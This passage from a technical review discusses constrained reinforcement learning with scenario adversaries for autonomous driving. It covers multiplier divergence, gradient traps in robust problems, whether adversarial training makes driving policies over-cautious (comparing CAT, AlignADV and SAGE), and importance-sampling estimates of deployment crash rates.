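Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove that a teacher and a student can converge without assuming that they reach an equilibrium first. The teacher holds a fixed, finite set of levels and learns the probability $y_i$ of each one. The student has parameters $x$, and $s_i(x)$ is its regret, or minus its return, on level $i$. Together they solve

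$$\min_x\;\max_y\;\sum_i y_i\,s_i(x)+\alpha\,\mathcal H(y).$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(y)$ is largest when all levels are equally likely. Adding it makes the objective strongly concave in $y$, so the teacher has a single best response to each student, and gradient steps reliably find that response.

The theorem guarantees that training will at some point visit a policy at which the gradient of the teacher's best-response score is close to zero. That policy may not be the final one or the best one overall. The assumptions include bounded rewards, a smooth policy with some random exploration, and a minimum probability for every level.

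The practical algorithm departs from the theorem. It usually replaces levels during training and trains the policy with PPO, a standard algorithm. It can also score levels by a version of learnability, which makes the game no longer zero-sum. Over ten training runs per method, it beat earlier methods on two of three benchmarks. On the maze benchmark, where true regret can be computed, the version that scored levels by true regret did far better than the other methods on the hardest solvable levels.

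A cost budget would fit this theory, like SAMPLR's, if $\lambda$ were fixed. A learned multiplier causes trouble. It works against the policy, as the teacher does, so the two form a joint opponent that maximises

$$\sum_i y_i\big[\lambda(C_i-d)-R_i\big]+\alpha\,\mathcal H(y),$$

where $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the policy's expected reward and cost on level $i$. The product of $\lambda$ and $y_i$ means that this is no longer concave in both together. A large enough penalty on $\lambda^2$ would restore concavity, but $\lambda$ would then be proportional to the excess cost, and a policy that needs any penalty at all would stay over budget.

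The theorem also requires bounded rewards, and the penalised reward is unbounded if the multiplier has no upper limit. The policy step size the theorem allows is inversely proportional to the cube of a constant that grows with the rewards, so once the penalty dominates, doubling $\lambda$ cuts that step roughly eightfold. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the adversary pursues cost alone while the policy optimises the Lagrangian, because the game is then not zero-sum.

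### Slowing the adversary down

One remedy for a changing scenario mix is to update the adversary rarely, so that the policy and the multiplier can settle between updates, but settling takes a long time in the driving example. If $\lambda$ has reached 8 when the mix returns to normal, the balanced policy's cost is only 0.00514 under budget, so $\lambda$ takes about 950 rounds to fall back to 3.1 at a step size of 1.

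The theory supports the opposite approach. Monette and colleagues require the adversarial teacher to learn much faster than the student policy, so that the student always trains against something close to the teacher's best response. Since the multiplier should be slower than the policy, the natural order is a fast adversary, a slower policy and an even slower multiplier. Bossens and Nitanda's practical algorithm for robust constrained problems also leaves the adversary free to move, and lets the policy take larger steps when the adversary moves.

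Making the adversary update more slowly or more quickly than the multiplier doesn't help if the adversary settles on a mix of scenarios where the policy can't meet the cost budget. If it settles on half routine driving and half cut-ins, for example, $\lambda$ goes to infinity either way.

### A multiplier that follows deployment episodes

The remaining remedy is to update $\lambda$ from costs under the deployment mix instead of the adversary's mix. The algorithm can estimate these costs by reweighting the training costs, or by running a separate batch of episodes drawn from the deployment mix and used only for measurement. On the half-and-half mix, training at $\lambda=0$ would produce the balanced policy, which has a deployment cost of 0.00486, so $\lambda$ would stay at zero.

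Because the deployment mix does not change, the multiplier only has to track changes in the policy, so it can be updated slowly, as the convergence proofs require. Slow updates also reduce the effect of noise in the cost estimates. In a batch of 100 deployment episodes, the balanced policy's measured cost has a standard error of 0.007, which is larger than the gap between the policy's cost and the budget. An integral rule with a small step averages this noise over many rounds, but a large proportional term would carry it directly into the penalty. Stooke and colleagues had to smooth their proportional and derivative terms for the same reason.

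If the policy's updates still use unweighted costs from the adversary's episodes, the policy and the multiplier are no longer optimising the same Lagrangian. The usual proofs then don't apply, even though the method picks the right policy in this example. Weighting the policy's rewards and costs as well would restore a common objective. The argument for this remedy is based on the arithmetic of the constraint. The experiments with PID control, ADRC and ACPO don't test it, because none of them includes a scenario adversary.

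### When reward and constraint gradients cancel

Even with the multiplier held at its ideal value, training can get stuck at a poor policy when the worst-case environment for reward differs from the one for cost.

In an invented example, a car on a two-lane road either stays in its lane or changes to the other at each step. In one of two possible environments, staying in the left lane causes a near miss and forces the car into the right lane, where staying is safe. The other environment is the mirror image. Changing lanes is safe in both. The objective is to minimise worst-case near misses in the left lane, and the constraint limits worst-case near misses in the right lane. The discount factor is 0.9, and the car is equally likely to start in either lane.

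A car that always stays in its lane has a worst-case cost of 0.5 on both counts, while a car that changes lane at every step has zero on both. If the car that always stays instead changes out of the left lane 1% of the time, near misses in the left lane fall by 0.005. Near misses in the right lane rise by about 0.085, because when the right lane is the dangerous one, the car now keeps leaving its safe lane. Changing out of the right lane has the same effect with the lanes swapped. With $\lambda=1$, every small change makes the total worse, so gradient training stays at the policy of always staying.

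Kitamura et al. (2024) proved that such traps exist for every discount factor $\gamma$. The gap to the best policy can be at least $3\gamma/16$ of the largest possible total cost, or about 17% at $\gamma=0.9$. For some constraint limits, the trap appears at exactly the $\lambda$ that a Lagrangian method searches for.

Their remedy is the epigraph form, which never adds the two gradients together. Let $f(\pi)$ be the worst-case objective cost and $h(\pi)$ the worst-case excess over the constraint limit. The method looks for the smallest target $y$ that satisfies

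$$\min_\pi\;\max\{\,f(\pi)-y,\;h(\pi)\,\}\le 0 .$$

An outer loop searches for $y$ by bisection, raising it when the resulting policy can't meet both requirements and lowering it otherwise. An inner loop updates the policy with the gradient of whichever term is larger. On small random problems with five constraints, this method quickly found low-cost policies within the limits, while the Lagrangian baseline found none in some settings.

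The reformulation is exact, and the outer loop works whenever the inner one does. The mistake that led to the paper's erratum was in the proof that gradient descent solves the inner problem. Gradient descent can fail to solve it on the two-lane road. If $f$ and $h$ are equally far above their targets, any small change lowers one a little and raises the other by more. Only the larger excess counts, so the car that always stays is stuck again.

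*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) constructs a robust problem with the same kind of trap but no constraint. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives another, with three states and two environments. In that example, gradient descent stays near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy achieves 0.1. The paper also proves that deciding whether any policy meets a set of robust constraints is NP-hard. So when $\lambda$ keeps rising, there is no known efficient way in general to tell whether the constraint is impossible to meet or the policy is stuck.

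They do identify cases where gradient descent works if training can start in every state, such as when each policy has a single worst-case transition rule. Penalizing departures from an estimated model can ensure this, and the resulting worst case has the same exponential form as an adversary anchored to recorded traffic. This gives anchored adversaries some theoretical support. However, the bound on the number of updates grows with the 18th power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it is little help in predicting actual training times. A cost budget also brings the problem back, because at a policy where the objective and the constraint tie, each may have its own worst-case rule.

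*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* uses no multiplier, so none can diverge. Like the simpler algorithm it builds on, it switches between improving reward and reducing cost. The simpler algorithm can oscillate when the policy is close to its limit, so the robust version stores the best reward reached within the limits and uses it as a target. In a 4-by-6 grid with a cost limit of 0.2, the robust version learned a longer route that stays safe on slippery ground, while the non-robust one took the shortest route. On the half-and-half driving mix, though, the robust version would use every update to reduce cost and also end up with the timid policy. With a violation tolerance below 0.0005, it would never find a policy it could save.

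### What a record of λ would show

It is unclear whether anyone has published values of the multiplier $\lambda$ from training against a learned scenario adversary. Stooke and colleagues plot the multiplier, but on tasks without an adversary. Monette and colleagues use a learned adversary but no cost budget, so their method has no multiplier.

For each round, a useful record would include $\lambda$, the cost on the training episodes, the share of each scenario class in those episodes, and the cost on a separate sample from the deployment mix. If $\lambda$ oscillates while the scenario shares stay constant, the multiplier needs damping. If it rises and falls with the share of cut-ins, it is responding to the adversary's changes to the scenario mix. A multiplier that settles while deployment cost is far below the budget suggests that the policy is too conservative.

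Someone who saw only the curve for $\lambda$ could easily conclude, wrongly, that training had converged. On the half-and-half mix, $\lambda$ would climb to 7.7 in the first 187 rounds and then look flat, because it would rise by only 1 over the next 2,000. The cost curves would show a training cost stuck at 0.0105, just over the budget, and a deployment cost of 0.00236, less than a quarter of the budget.

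## Whether adversarial training makes policies over-cautious in ordinary conditions

Training on the half-and-half mix produced a policy that used less than a quarter of its budget in deployment. The policy may be over-cautious, but low cost alone doesn't show this, because a skilled policy can also incur little cost. Over-caution is the reward a policy gives up unnecessarily on the deployment mix. To measure it, researchers need to compare the policy with a second one, trained for the same budget on the deployment mix itself, using test scenarios from that mix that neither policy has seen.

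### Measuring the lost reward

Let $\pi_d$ be the policy that earns the most on the deployment mix $p$ while staying within the budget $d$. For a policy $\pi$ that also meets the budget, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[V_r^{\pi_d}(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[V_r^{\pi}(x)\big].$$

Among the three invented driving policies, the balanced one uses 49% of the budget and the timid one 24%. Both leave more than half of it unused, but compared with the best of the three, the balanced policy loses nothing and the timid one loses 0.367. The best random mixture drives assertively in about 68% of episodes and uses the whole budget. The balanced policy loses only 0.016 against that mixture, so using the rest of its budget would gain it almost nothing.

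$\pi_d$ is known only in toy examples, so the comparison policy is the best one that ordinary training produced. If that training was too short or had too little data, the adversarially trained policy may earn more reward than the comparison policy, which would make the measured loss negative.

Driving researchers rarely report reward in a form that outsiders can interpret, so readers have to rely on more concrete measures. The most common is route completion, which falls when a car drives too slowly but also when a crash ends the drive early, so a low score can reflect either caution or danger. Average speed is a better measure of caution, provided that both policies drive the same scenes. Headway, the time a car would need to reach the current position of the car in front, shows excessive following distances. Time spent stopped identifies a car that drives at normal speed but waits at a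 junction without accepting any gap in traffic.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), ten people drove in a virtual-reality simulator under the same conditions as the learned policies. Their average progress is another baseline for what is normal in that traffic, although people don't drive to a stated cost budget either.

When one policy is slower but safer than another, researchers have to compare them at equal cost. They can train several policies with the adversary and several without, each for a different budget, and plot average reward against average cost on the deployment mix. If the adversarially trained policy lies on the same curve as the others, only further towards low cost, a looser training budget would recover the reward. If it lies below the curve, adversarial training has produced behaviour that is useless at any budget. The timid policy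 is an example of the first case, because it would be the right choice of the three if the budget were 0.003, but the actual budget is looser.

### Cars that became timid

The most extreme case comes from motorway driving. In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) trained a car to follow another car controlled by an adversary. Training against a fixed adversary produced a policy that stayed safe by dropping far behind, with an average headway of 21 seconds. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), that is a gap of 630 metres, while drivers are commonly advised to leave about two seconds, or 60 metres.

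Most of the over-caution disappeared when the policy was trained against several adversaries and with a distillation loss, which penalises it for departing from the original policy's behaviour in ordinary driving. The distillation loss depends on having an original policy that already drives well in ordinary conditions. It also explicitly preserves that policy's behaviour, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

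The hand-written attacks that Zhang and colleagues compared with CAT had a milder effect, but the policies were tested on recorded traffic, the relevant condition here. The policy trained on those attacks crashed less but lost ten points of route completion. CAT's policy crashed even less and lost almost no completion, so most of the other policy's lost progress was unnecessary for safety.

FREA's result is harder to classify because, in ordinary traffic in one simulated town, its policy drove more slowly but also had fewer collisions. The reduction in collisions may justify the lower speed, but we can't tell without comparing it to a policy trained on ordinary traffic to the same collision rate.

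### AlignADV

*From Attacks to Curricula* (June 2026) is the best recent evidence on the other side. Its method, AlignADV, is meant to prevent the caution that unsolvable attacks supposedly cause. It starts from CAT's generator, the motion model DenseTNT. One part of the method changes which attacks the generator produces, and the other chooses which scenes the policy practises.

The first part works as follows.

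1. As in CAT, DenseTNT proposes 32 future paths for one vehicle.
2. A rule-based expert drives the scene once for each path. The expert reads the other vehicles' future positions from the simulator, brakes for predicted frontal or side collisions, and accelerates away from a car approaching from behind if the road ahead is clear.
3. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.
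4. The algorithm pairs a solvable path with an unsolvable one and trains the generator to prefer the first. If all 32 are unsolvable, it prefers the path that lets the expert get further. It skips scenes in which all 32 are solvable.

The training in the last step uses direct preference optimization, a method from language-model research. Write $G_0$ for the original generator, $G$ for the one in training, and $\tau_w$ and $\tau_l$ for the preferred and rejected paths. The loss for one pair is

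$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{G(\tau_w)}{G_0(\tau_w)}-\beta\log\frac{G(\tau_l)}{G_0(\tau_l)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The loss falls as $G$ makes the preferred path more likely than $G_0$ did and the rejected path less likely. Because the formula contains only these ratios, the generator keeps $G_0$ as its reference point and has no reason to forget how people drive.

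Fine-tuning reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, which raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The smallest time-to-collision in a scene still averaged about 0.58 seconds, so the attacks left about as little time to react as before. However, the expert used to judge solvability has access to every other car's upcoming movements, and the same scene may be much harder for a policy that has to predict them.

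The second part predicts which scenes the current policy will fail in, without driving through all of them. It first records the policy's steering and acceleration in 149 fixed test situations, a list of 298 numbers that *From Attacks to Curricula* calls a behavioural fingerprint. A neural network combines the fingerprint with information about the scene: the actions the current policy would take in 20 states from an earlier drive there, and the values that the policy and two expert policies estimate for those actions. The network then outputs a success probability $\hat p$. Its predictions were correct about 73% of the time. In the tenth of cases where it rated failure most likely, they were correct 88.5% of the time. Removing the fingerprint lowered that figure only to 87.4%, so most of the information came from the other inputs.

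AlignADV then gives each scene a sampling weight of $1-\hat p$ and updates it every 25,000 steps. Unlike the learnability score, this weight is highest for scenes the policy almost always fails. Rutherford and colleagues found that ranking by failure works badly when some scenes are unsolvable, so AlignADV's sampler depends on its generator having removed those scenes.

The chance that an episode receives a new attack at step $t$ of $T$ is $\min(0.9,\;1.8\,t/T)$, which rises from zero to 90% at the halfway point and then stays there.

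The experiment used 480 scenes from the Waymo dataset, 382 for training and 98 for testing. Every policy trained with TD3 for up to a million steps. The policies in the first three rows below trained on randomly chosen scenes and differ in the traffic they faced. Those in the last three rows trained with the solvable attacks and differ in how their scenes were chosen.

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Cost, recorded traffic | Crashes, attacked | Route completed, attacked |
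|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65 ± 2.70% | 73.69 ± 1.99% | 0.482 | 40.31% | 65.77% |
| Unrestricted attacks (CAT) | 15.95 ± 1.30% | 75.73 ± 1.53% | 0.461 | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.79 ± 2.57% | 77.84 ± 1.14% | 0.432 | 33.27% | 70.10% |
| Solvable, fixed difficulty ranking | 14.70 ± 2.32% | 74.47 ± 2.44% | 0.468 | 35.50% | 66.21% |
| Solvable, ranked by past results | 14.85 ± 1.07% | 77.13 ± 0.69% | 0.434 | 34.97% | 69.22% |
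| Solvable, ranked by predicted failure (AlignADV) | 11.80 ± 1.78% | 79.30 ± 1.54% | 0.404 | 31.37% | 71.66% |

In recorded traffic, AlignADV's policy crashed less and completed more of its route than the policy trained only on recorded traffic. These results do not support the usual worry that adversarial training makes policies over-cautious. Even training against CAT's unrestricted attacks improved ordinary driving.

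Some of AlignADV's 5.6-point gain in completion probably comes from having fewer crashes. If a crash ends a drive halfway through on average, removing about seven crashes per hundred drives adds about 3.4 points. The results don't include average speed, which would have shown whether the car also made better progress between crashes.

The individual steps in the table are much less certain than the overall change. With 98 test scenes, one crash changes the crash rate by about one percentage point, so the gain from making the attacks solvable (15.95% to 14.79%) amounts to about one scene. The gain from AlignADV over recorded traffic amounts to seven scenes.

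Equal-cost comparisons are useful because crash rate and route completion alone can make a worse policy look over-cautious. The policy trained with the fixed difficulty ranking crashed about as often as the one trained with random selection (14.70% against 14.79%) but completed 3.4 points less of the route. Its total cost was also higher, at 0.468 against 0.432, so it drove worse overall.

### Where the claim about caution comes from

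*From Attacks to Curricula* says unsolvable scenarios are known to make policies conservative and to reduce completion and efficiency in normal traffic. It cites Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Breaking Through Safety Performance Stagnation in Autonomous Vehicles with Dense Learning*, published in *Nature Communications*, for both claims. The table in *From Attacks to Curricula* doesn't show the effect, since the unrestricted attacks raised completion from 73.69% to 75.73%.

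University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), an account of that study for general readers, describes a different problem. Engineers find a weakness in a driving system and train the system on simulated variations of it, but later another side of the same weakness appears, or an entirely new one. Henry Liu, who directs the university's Mcity test facility, calls this the seesaw problem. The researchers found that training on crashes and near misses together works better than adding more crash data. On the Mcity test track, this improved the vehicle's safety performance by 90%.

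The account doesn't mention over-caution or unsolvable scenarios and gives no figures for speed or completion, so the 90% gain may or may not have come with slower driving. A seesaw could also occur with or without slower driving. For example, a car that learns to brake for merging lorries may become timid near them, or it may start to misjudge cyclists.

Every near miss is a solvable scenario because, as Liu points out, the vehicle got through without a crash, whereas a crash may have been unavoidable. A near miss also shows the policy which manoeuvre worked, while a set of crashes shows only what failed. In simulated tests, near misses occur about a thousand times as often as crashes. A designer who can't trust a learned solvability check could get much of the same protection by selecting near misses, but this would leave out avoidable emergencies that the current policy never survives.

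### SAGE

In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that stayed fast under attack, while policies trained on cruder attacks slowed down. They expected training on attacks that are physically possible but extremely unlikely to make policies cautious. Their generator, SAGE, therefore lets the user choose how much realism to give up to make scenarios more dangerous.

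SAGE also fine-tunes DenseTNT on pairs of paths. Any path that stays on the road and misses parked or slow vehicles beats any path that doesn't. Among the paths that pass, a score decides. The score rises with the threat to the policy's car and falls with harsh acceleration, very sharp turns and spinning at low speed. Nie and colleagues trained two versions of the model. One gives threat a weight of 0.9 and realism 0.1, and the other reverses the weights. To get anything in between, they average the parameters of the two networks:

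$$\theta(s)=(1-s)\,\theta_{\text{realistic}}+s\,\theta_{\text{aggressive}},\qquad 0\le s\le1 .$$

A single number $s$ thus sets how aggressive the attacks are, and changing it requires no retraining. The attacks hit a car that follows its recorded path in 16% of scenes when the weight on threat is zero, 50% when it is one half, and 76% at full weight.

During policy training, the share of episodes with attacks rises from 10% to 90% by the halfway point, while the weight on threat rises from 0.5 to 1, making the attacks more aggressive. Nie and colleagues introduced this schedule to keep the policy from forgetting how to drive in normal traffic. They trained on 300 scenes and tested on 70. Under SAGE's strongest attacks, the policies compared as follows:

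| Training | Crashes | Route completed | Average speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 62% | 8.77 | 0.68 |
| Hand-written attacks | 33% | 50% | 5.99 | 0.72 |
| CAT | 37% | 58% | 6.85 | 0.70 |
| SAGE | 31% | 69% | 8.98 | 0.61 |

The policy trained on hand-written attacks drove 32% slower than the one trained on recorded traffic, and CAT's policy drove 22% slower. SAGE's policy drove slightly faster and crashed least. Slowing down can be the right response to an attack, so these speeds alone don't show that the slower policies were over-cautious. But SAGE's policy was safer without slowing down, which suggests that the other two slowed more than they needed to. Nie and colleagues report that SAGE's policy also performed best overall in recorded traffic, which they attribute to the gradual schedule.

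Each policy tends to do best against the attacks it trained on, which complicates any test under attack. When Nie and colleagues tested the policies on CAT's attacks, CAT's policy had the lowest crash rate, at 29.8%, followed by SAGE's at 30.7%. On the hand-written attacks, the policy trained on them had the lowest crash rate, at 29.3%, compared with 33.4% for SAGE's. SAGE's policy completed the largest share of the route in both tests. The policy trained on hand-written attacks completed the smallest share in both. On the hand-written attacks it completed 55.6%, compared with 64.2% for the policy trained without attacks.

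### CAT in three papers

CAT's policy appears over-cautious in one of these papers but not in another. Under attack, it completed 58% of the route in Nie and colleagues' main comparison and 67.68% in *From Attacks to Curricula*, although both used the same simulator, learning algorithm and motion model.

Most of the gap seems to come from testing the policy against different attacks. On CAT's own attacks, Nie and colleagues' version of the policy completed 66.0% of the route, close to the 67.62% that Zhang and colleagues reported. The 58% came from SAGE's attacks, which were not part of CAT's training. The papers also used different subsets of the Waymo scenes and split them differently, which could easily move a result by a few points with test sets of 70 to 100 scenes.

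Comparing each CAT policy with the same paper's policy trained on recorded traffic removes some of these differences. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Test | Change in crashes | Change in route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original CAT experiment, recorded traffic | −6.5 | −0.4 |
| AlignADV experiment, recorded traffic | −2.7 | +2.0 |
| Original CAT experiment, attacked | −15.2 | +4.1 |
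| AlignADV experiment, attacked | −4.5 | +1.9 |
| SAGE experiment, CAT's attacks | −15.6 | −0.5 |
| SAGE experiment, SAGE's attacks | −7 | −4 |

Crashes fell every time. Completion changed little in recorded traffic and fell clearly only under SAGE's attacks. The 58% does not show that CAT makes a policy over-cautious on ordinary roads.

Training against hand-written attacks reduced completion by ten points in Zhang and colleagues' tests on recorded traffic and by nine to twelve points in Nie and colleagues' three tests under attack. This is the most consistent result about caution in these driving studies.

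### Possible causes

Over-caution is usually blamed on unsolvable scenarios, but the evidence for this is weak. In AlignADV's comparison, removing them raised completion by 2.1 points, which is small relative to the variation between runs. Only about 4% of all the paths the original generator proposed were unsolvable, but CAT picks the most threatening one, so the attacks the policy met may have been unsolvable far more often.

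SAGE doesn't fit this explanation well. It has no solvability check, and it gives early collisions a higher threat score because they are harder to avoid, yet its policy drove faster than any of the others. Unsolvable scenes probably do harm when there are enough of them, but their presence alone doesn't make a policy slow.

The realism of the attacks explains somewhat more. Against a trained driving policy, the hand-written attacks had a penalty of 113.7 for physically implausible motion, compared with about 3.0 for CAT's and 2.5 for SAGE's. They also hit that policy in 66% of scenes, against about 30% for CAT and 28% for SAGE. The slowest policy therefore trained on the attacks that were both the least physically plausible and the most successful, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. CAT and SAGE hit about equally often, so the large difference in speed between their policies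 must have another source. CAT's attacks scored much worse than SAGE's for natural behaviour (8.2 against 1.5), which fits Nie and colleagues' explanation, but SAGE's gradual increase in aggression could also explain the difference.

The share of adversarial episodes matters less than one might expect. AlignADV and SAGE both used attacks in about 90% of episodes for half the training run, and both policies did well in recorded traffic. Judging by the invented driving policies, the reason may be that the share needed to favour a timid policy depends on how collisions are penalised. If training mixes routine driving with cut-ins and the reward includes a fixed penalty of 5 per collision, the balanced policy scores higher than the timid one until cut-ins make up 71% of episodes. With a penalty of 10, that threshold falls to 40%, and with a penalty of 3, the balanced policy scores higher at any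 share. Under a cost budget of 0.01, the multiplier starts to favour the timid policy when cut-ins exceed 8% of episodes.

A fixed adversary can by itself make a policy cautious, because once the policy has found one safe response, nothing in training pushes it towards a better one. For example, keeping a very long headway defeats any attack by the car in front. ARC's results are consistent with this, as are Zhang and colleagues'. In recorded traffic, their policy trained on attacks generated in advance completed less of its route than the one trained on attacks that CAT kept updating. Other changes could also explain these results, since ARC added the distillation loss and CAT's updates also aimed the attacks at the policy's current weaknesses.

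The last possible explanation for the good results is that the policies trained on recorded traffic may have been poor enough that almost any additional data would have helped. In AlignADV's experiment, an episode lasts at most 80 steps after the first second of history, so a million steps contain at least 12,500 episodes, or about 33 visits to each of the 382 scenes. The other cars repeat the same movements on every visit. An adversary replaces some of these repetitions with new traffic, but the policy might have learned just as much from harmless variations.

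The crash rates support this suspicion, because a policy that crashes in 19% of ordinary drives isn't near the limit of what ordinary training can achieve. A fair control would make the same number of random, plausible changes to the other cars' paths without aiming them at the policy, and another would use several thousand recorded scenes. If AlignADV still outperformed both controls, we could attribute its advantage to the danger in the scenarios.

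### Penalties instead of budgets

None of the driving policies trained with CAT, AlignADV or SAGE had a cost budget. Nie and colleagues count a cost of 1 for each crash and each departure from the road, and report the average total. They train the policy on a reward with fixed penalties for the same events and use the cost only to evaluate it. AlignADV likewise puts heavy penalties in the reward and uses cost only for evaluation.

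In recorded traffic, AlignADV's policies had average costs of 0.40 to 0.48 per drive. Under a budget of 0.45, for example, the policy trained with the full method would have passed, but those trained on recorded traffic and on CAT's attacks would both have failed. All of them would have failed under a real collision budget, which would be far lower. The experiments therefore can't show what a policy loses when its average cost is reduced from 0.40 to 0.01, the range where over-caution would be most likely to appear.

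In the SAGE comparison, CAT's policy had a lower crash rate than the policy trained on recorded traffic (37% compared with 44%) but a slightly higher total cost. If each crash counts once, the remaining cost comes from driving off the road, which happened 0.24 times per drive after training on recorded traffic, 0.33 after CAT and 0.39 after the hand-written attacks. CAT's policy seems to have avoided some crashes by swerving off the road. A budget that covers both kinds of event would therefore show no improvement, even though the crash rate clearly fell.

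Learners with cost budgets exist for driving. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* uses one with a Lagrange multiplier as a baseline, and varies the driving styles and density of the surrounding traffic. Such a learner could be trained on CAT's attacks without new theory, and its multiplier would then adjust in response to them.

So far, the evidence on training with both an adversary and a cost budget comes mostly from simulated robots, and it is less encouraging than the driving results. Xu and colleagues used a multiplier to train robots that resist attacks. In undisturbed episodes, these robots earned less reward than unprotected ones, even on a task where the unprotected robot already had zero cost. The attacks changed only what the robots observed, though, so the loss may be larger or smaller in traffic.

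## Whether results on hard scenarios predict cost in deployment

A high crash rate under attack is evidence that a policy has weaknesses. To tell whether the policy meets its cost budget, a designer also needs to know how often such attacks occur in deployment.

### From 99.2% success to 90.6% crashes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, obtained two very different results for the same policy. In their task, a simulated car has 300 metres and 30 seconds to move into the left lane, with three other cars around it. They tested one controller that uses hand-written rules about how large a gap must be, and another that learned when to start the manoeuvre by reinforcement learning. In ordinary simulated traffic, both succeeded in more than 99% of attempts, the learned one in 99.2%.

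They then trained 100 adversaries against each controller. An adversary controls the speed of all three surrounding cars and receives the negative of the controller's reward, minus a penalty if its cars break traffic rules. Each adversary starts from different random settings and stops learning at the first strategy that works, so the set covers a variety of attacks. The learned controller crashed in 90.6% of attempts against these adversaries.

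The cost in deployment also depends on the share $u$ of episodes that contain attacks like these, which the study doesn't estimate. Suppose each crash costs 1 and the budget is an average of 0.01 per episode. The 0.8% of failures in ordinary traffic may include attempts that ran out of time, so the crash rate there is between 0 and 0.8%. The average cost is therefore between $0.906u$ and $0.906u+0.008(1-u)$. The controller is sure to meet the budget if $u$ is below about 0.2% and sure to exceed it if $u$ is above about 1.1%. Three drivers who cooperate to cause a crash must be very rare, but milder versions of the same manoeuvres may not be.

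The 90.6% also depends on how heavily the adversary is penalised for breaking traffic rules. When Chen and colleagues cut the penalty to a tenth of its default weight, crash rates rose sharply, and the car behind learned to accelerate into the controller's car. The 99.2% is limited because only some of the starting distances came from recorded traffic. The speeds came from a normal distribution, and the other cars followed a standard formula for keeping their distance.

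Under attack, the rule-based controller completed only 7.1% of its lane changes. In most attempts the other cars blocked it, and it waited without crashing. Waiting loses reward but adds almost no cost toward the budget. Both controllers fail when judged by success under attack, so that measure misses their difference in cost.

### Sampling the deployment mix

The most direct way to measure deployment cost is to run the finished policy on episodes from the deployment mix. The balanced driving policy has an average cost of 0.00486. If each episode costs 0 or 1, a standard error of 10% of that average requires

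$$n=\frac{1-0.00486}{0.1^2\times0.00486}\approx 20{,}500$$

episodes. Checking the budget takes fewer. In 2,000 episodes, the balanced policy would have about 10 collisions, and a policy exactly at the budget of 0.01 would have about 20. Such a policy would have 10 or fewer only about 1% of the time.

If the designers know how common each scenario class is, they can measure the classes separately and combine the results. The best allocation gives each class a number of episodes proportional to its share $p(x)$ times the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of cost within it. The total is then

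$$n=\frac{\big(\sum_x p(x)\,\sigma(x)\big)^2}{(0.1\times0.00486)^2}=\frac{(0.98\times0.0447+0.019\times0.30)^2}{0.000486^2}\approx 10{,}400 .$$

About 9,200 of these episodes are routine driving and 1,200 are cut-ins. Unavoidable collisions need no episodes, because their cost is always 1. Cut-ins get about six times their natural share, but the total number of episodes falls only by half. One routine episode in 500 ends in a collision, and the label "routine" can't be used to predict which one. These rare collisions account for 88% of the remaining variance.

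Finer classes would greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose that all the routine collisions happen in an identifiable 1% of routine episodes, where the policy crashes one time in five. The same formula then gives about 390 episodes instead of 10,400. But this plan tests none of the other 99% of routine driving, so it works only if the designers already know that no collisions happen there. Showing with 95% confidence that the collision rate there is below 0.0005 would take about 6,000 episodes without a collision.

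### Naturalistic and adversarial driving environments

An adversary can supply that knowledge because it searches for the moments when a crash is possible. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, where the test environment leaves most traffic alone and intervenes at a few selected moments.

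1. A traffic model learned from recordings gives every nearby vehicle a probability $P(u)$ for each of 33 manoeuvres $u$: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations.
2. For each manoeuvre, the algorithm estimates the probability $m(u)$ that a crash with the tested car would follow. It uses standard driver models as stand-ins for the tested car, whose software it treats as a black box.
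3. It adds up $P(u)\,m(u)$ over each vehicle's manoeuvres and selects the vehicle with the largest sum. If every sum is zero, all the vehicles drive naturally.
4. The selected vehicle draws its manoeuvre from the distribution

$$q(u)=\varepsilon\,P(u)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{P(u)\,m(u)}{\sum_{u'}P(u')\,m(u')},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of natural behaviour that remains. All the other vehicles still draw from $P$.

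5. The algorithm records the ratio $P(u)/q(u)$ at each intervention. If the test ends in a crash, the crash counts as the product of these ratios.

For example, suppose a driver would naturally cut in with probability 0.001, no other manoeuvre is dangerous, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. In the test, the selected vehicle cuts in with probability 0.5005, so the ratio is 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002. If the cut-in leads to a crash, it counts as about 0.002 of a crash in the total.

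Training can use the same reweighting to apply a budget to the deployment mix. The estimate is unbiased under the same coverage condition, which any $\varepsilon$ above zero satisfies. To extend the estimate to graded costs, the algorithm multiplies each episode's total cost by its weight.

Earlier uses of this technique covered only short scenes with a few vehicles, because the ratios multiply. Feng and colleagues cite a result that the variance grows exponentially with the number of choices a test alters. Their environment altered only about 1.5% of the manoeuvres around the tested car, and they prove that the exponential term depends on those few choices rather than on all the traffic.

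Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars over stretches of 400 metres, until the uncertainty was 30% of the estimated crash rate. A car built from standard driver models needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million, about 500 times fewer. A car trained by reinforcement learning needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. These speed-ups are rough. When they repeated the experiment ten times at each of three values of $\varepsilon$, the average speed-up ranged from about 240 to 390 for the first car and from about 15,000 to 62,000 for the second.

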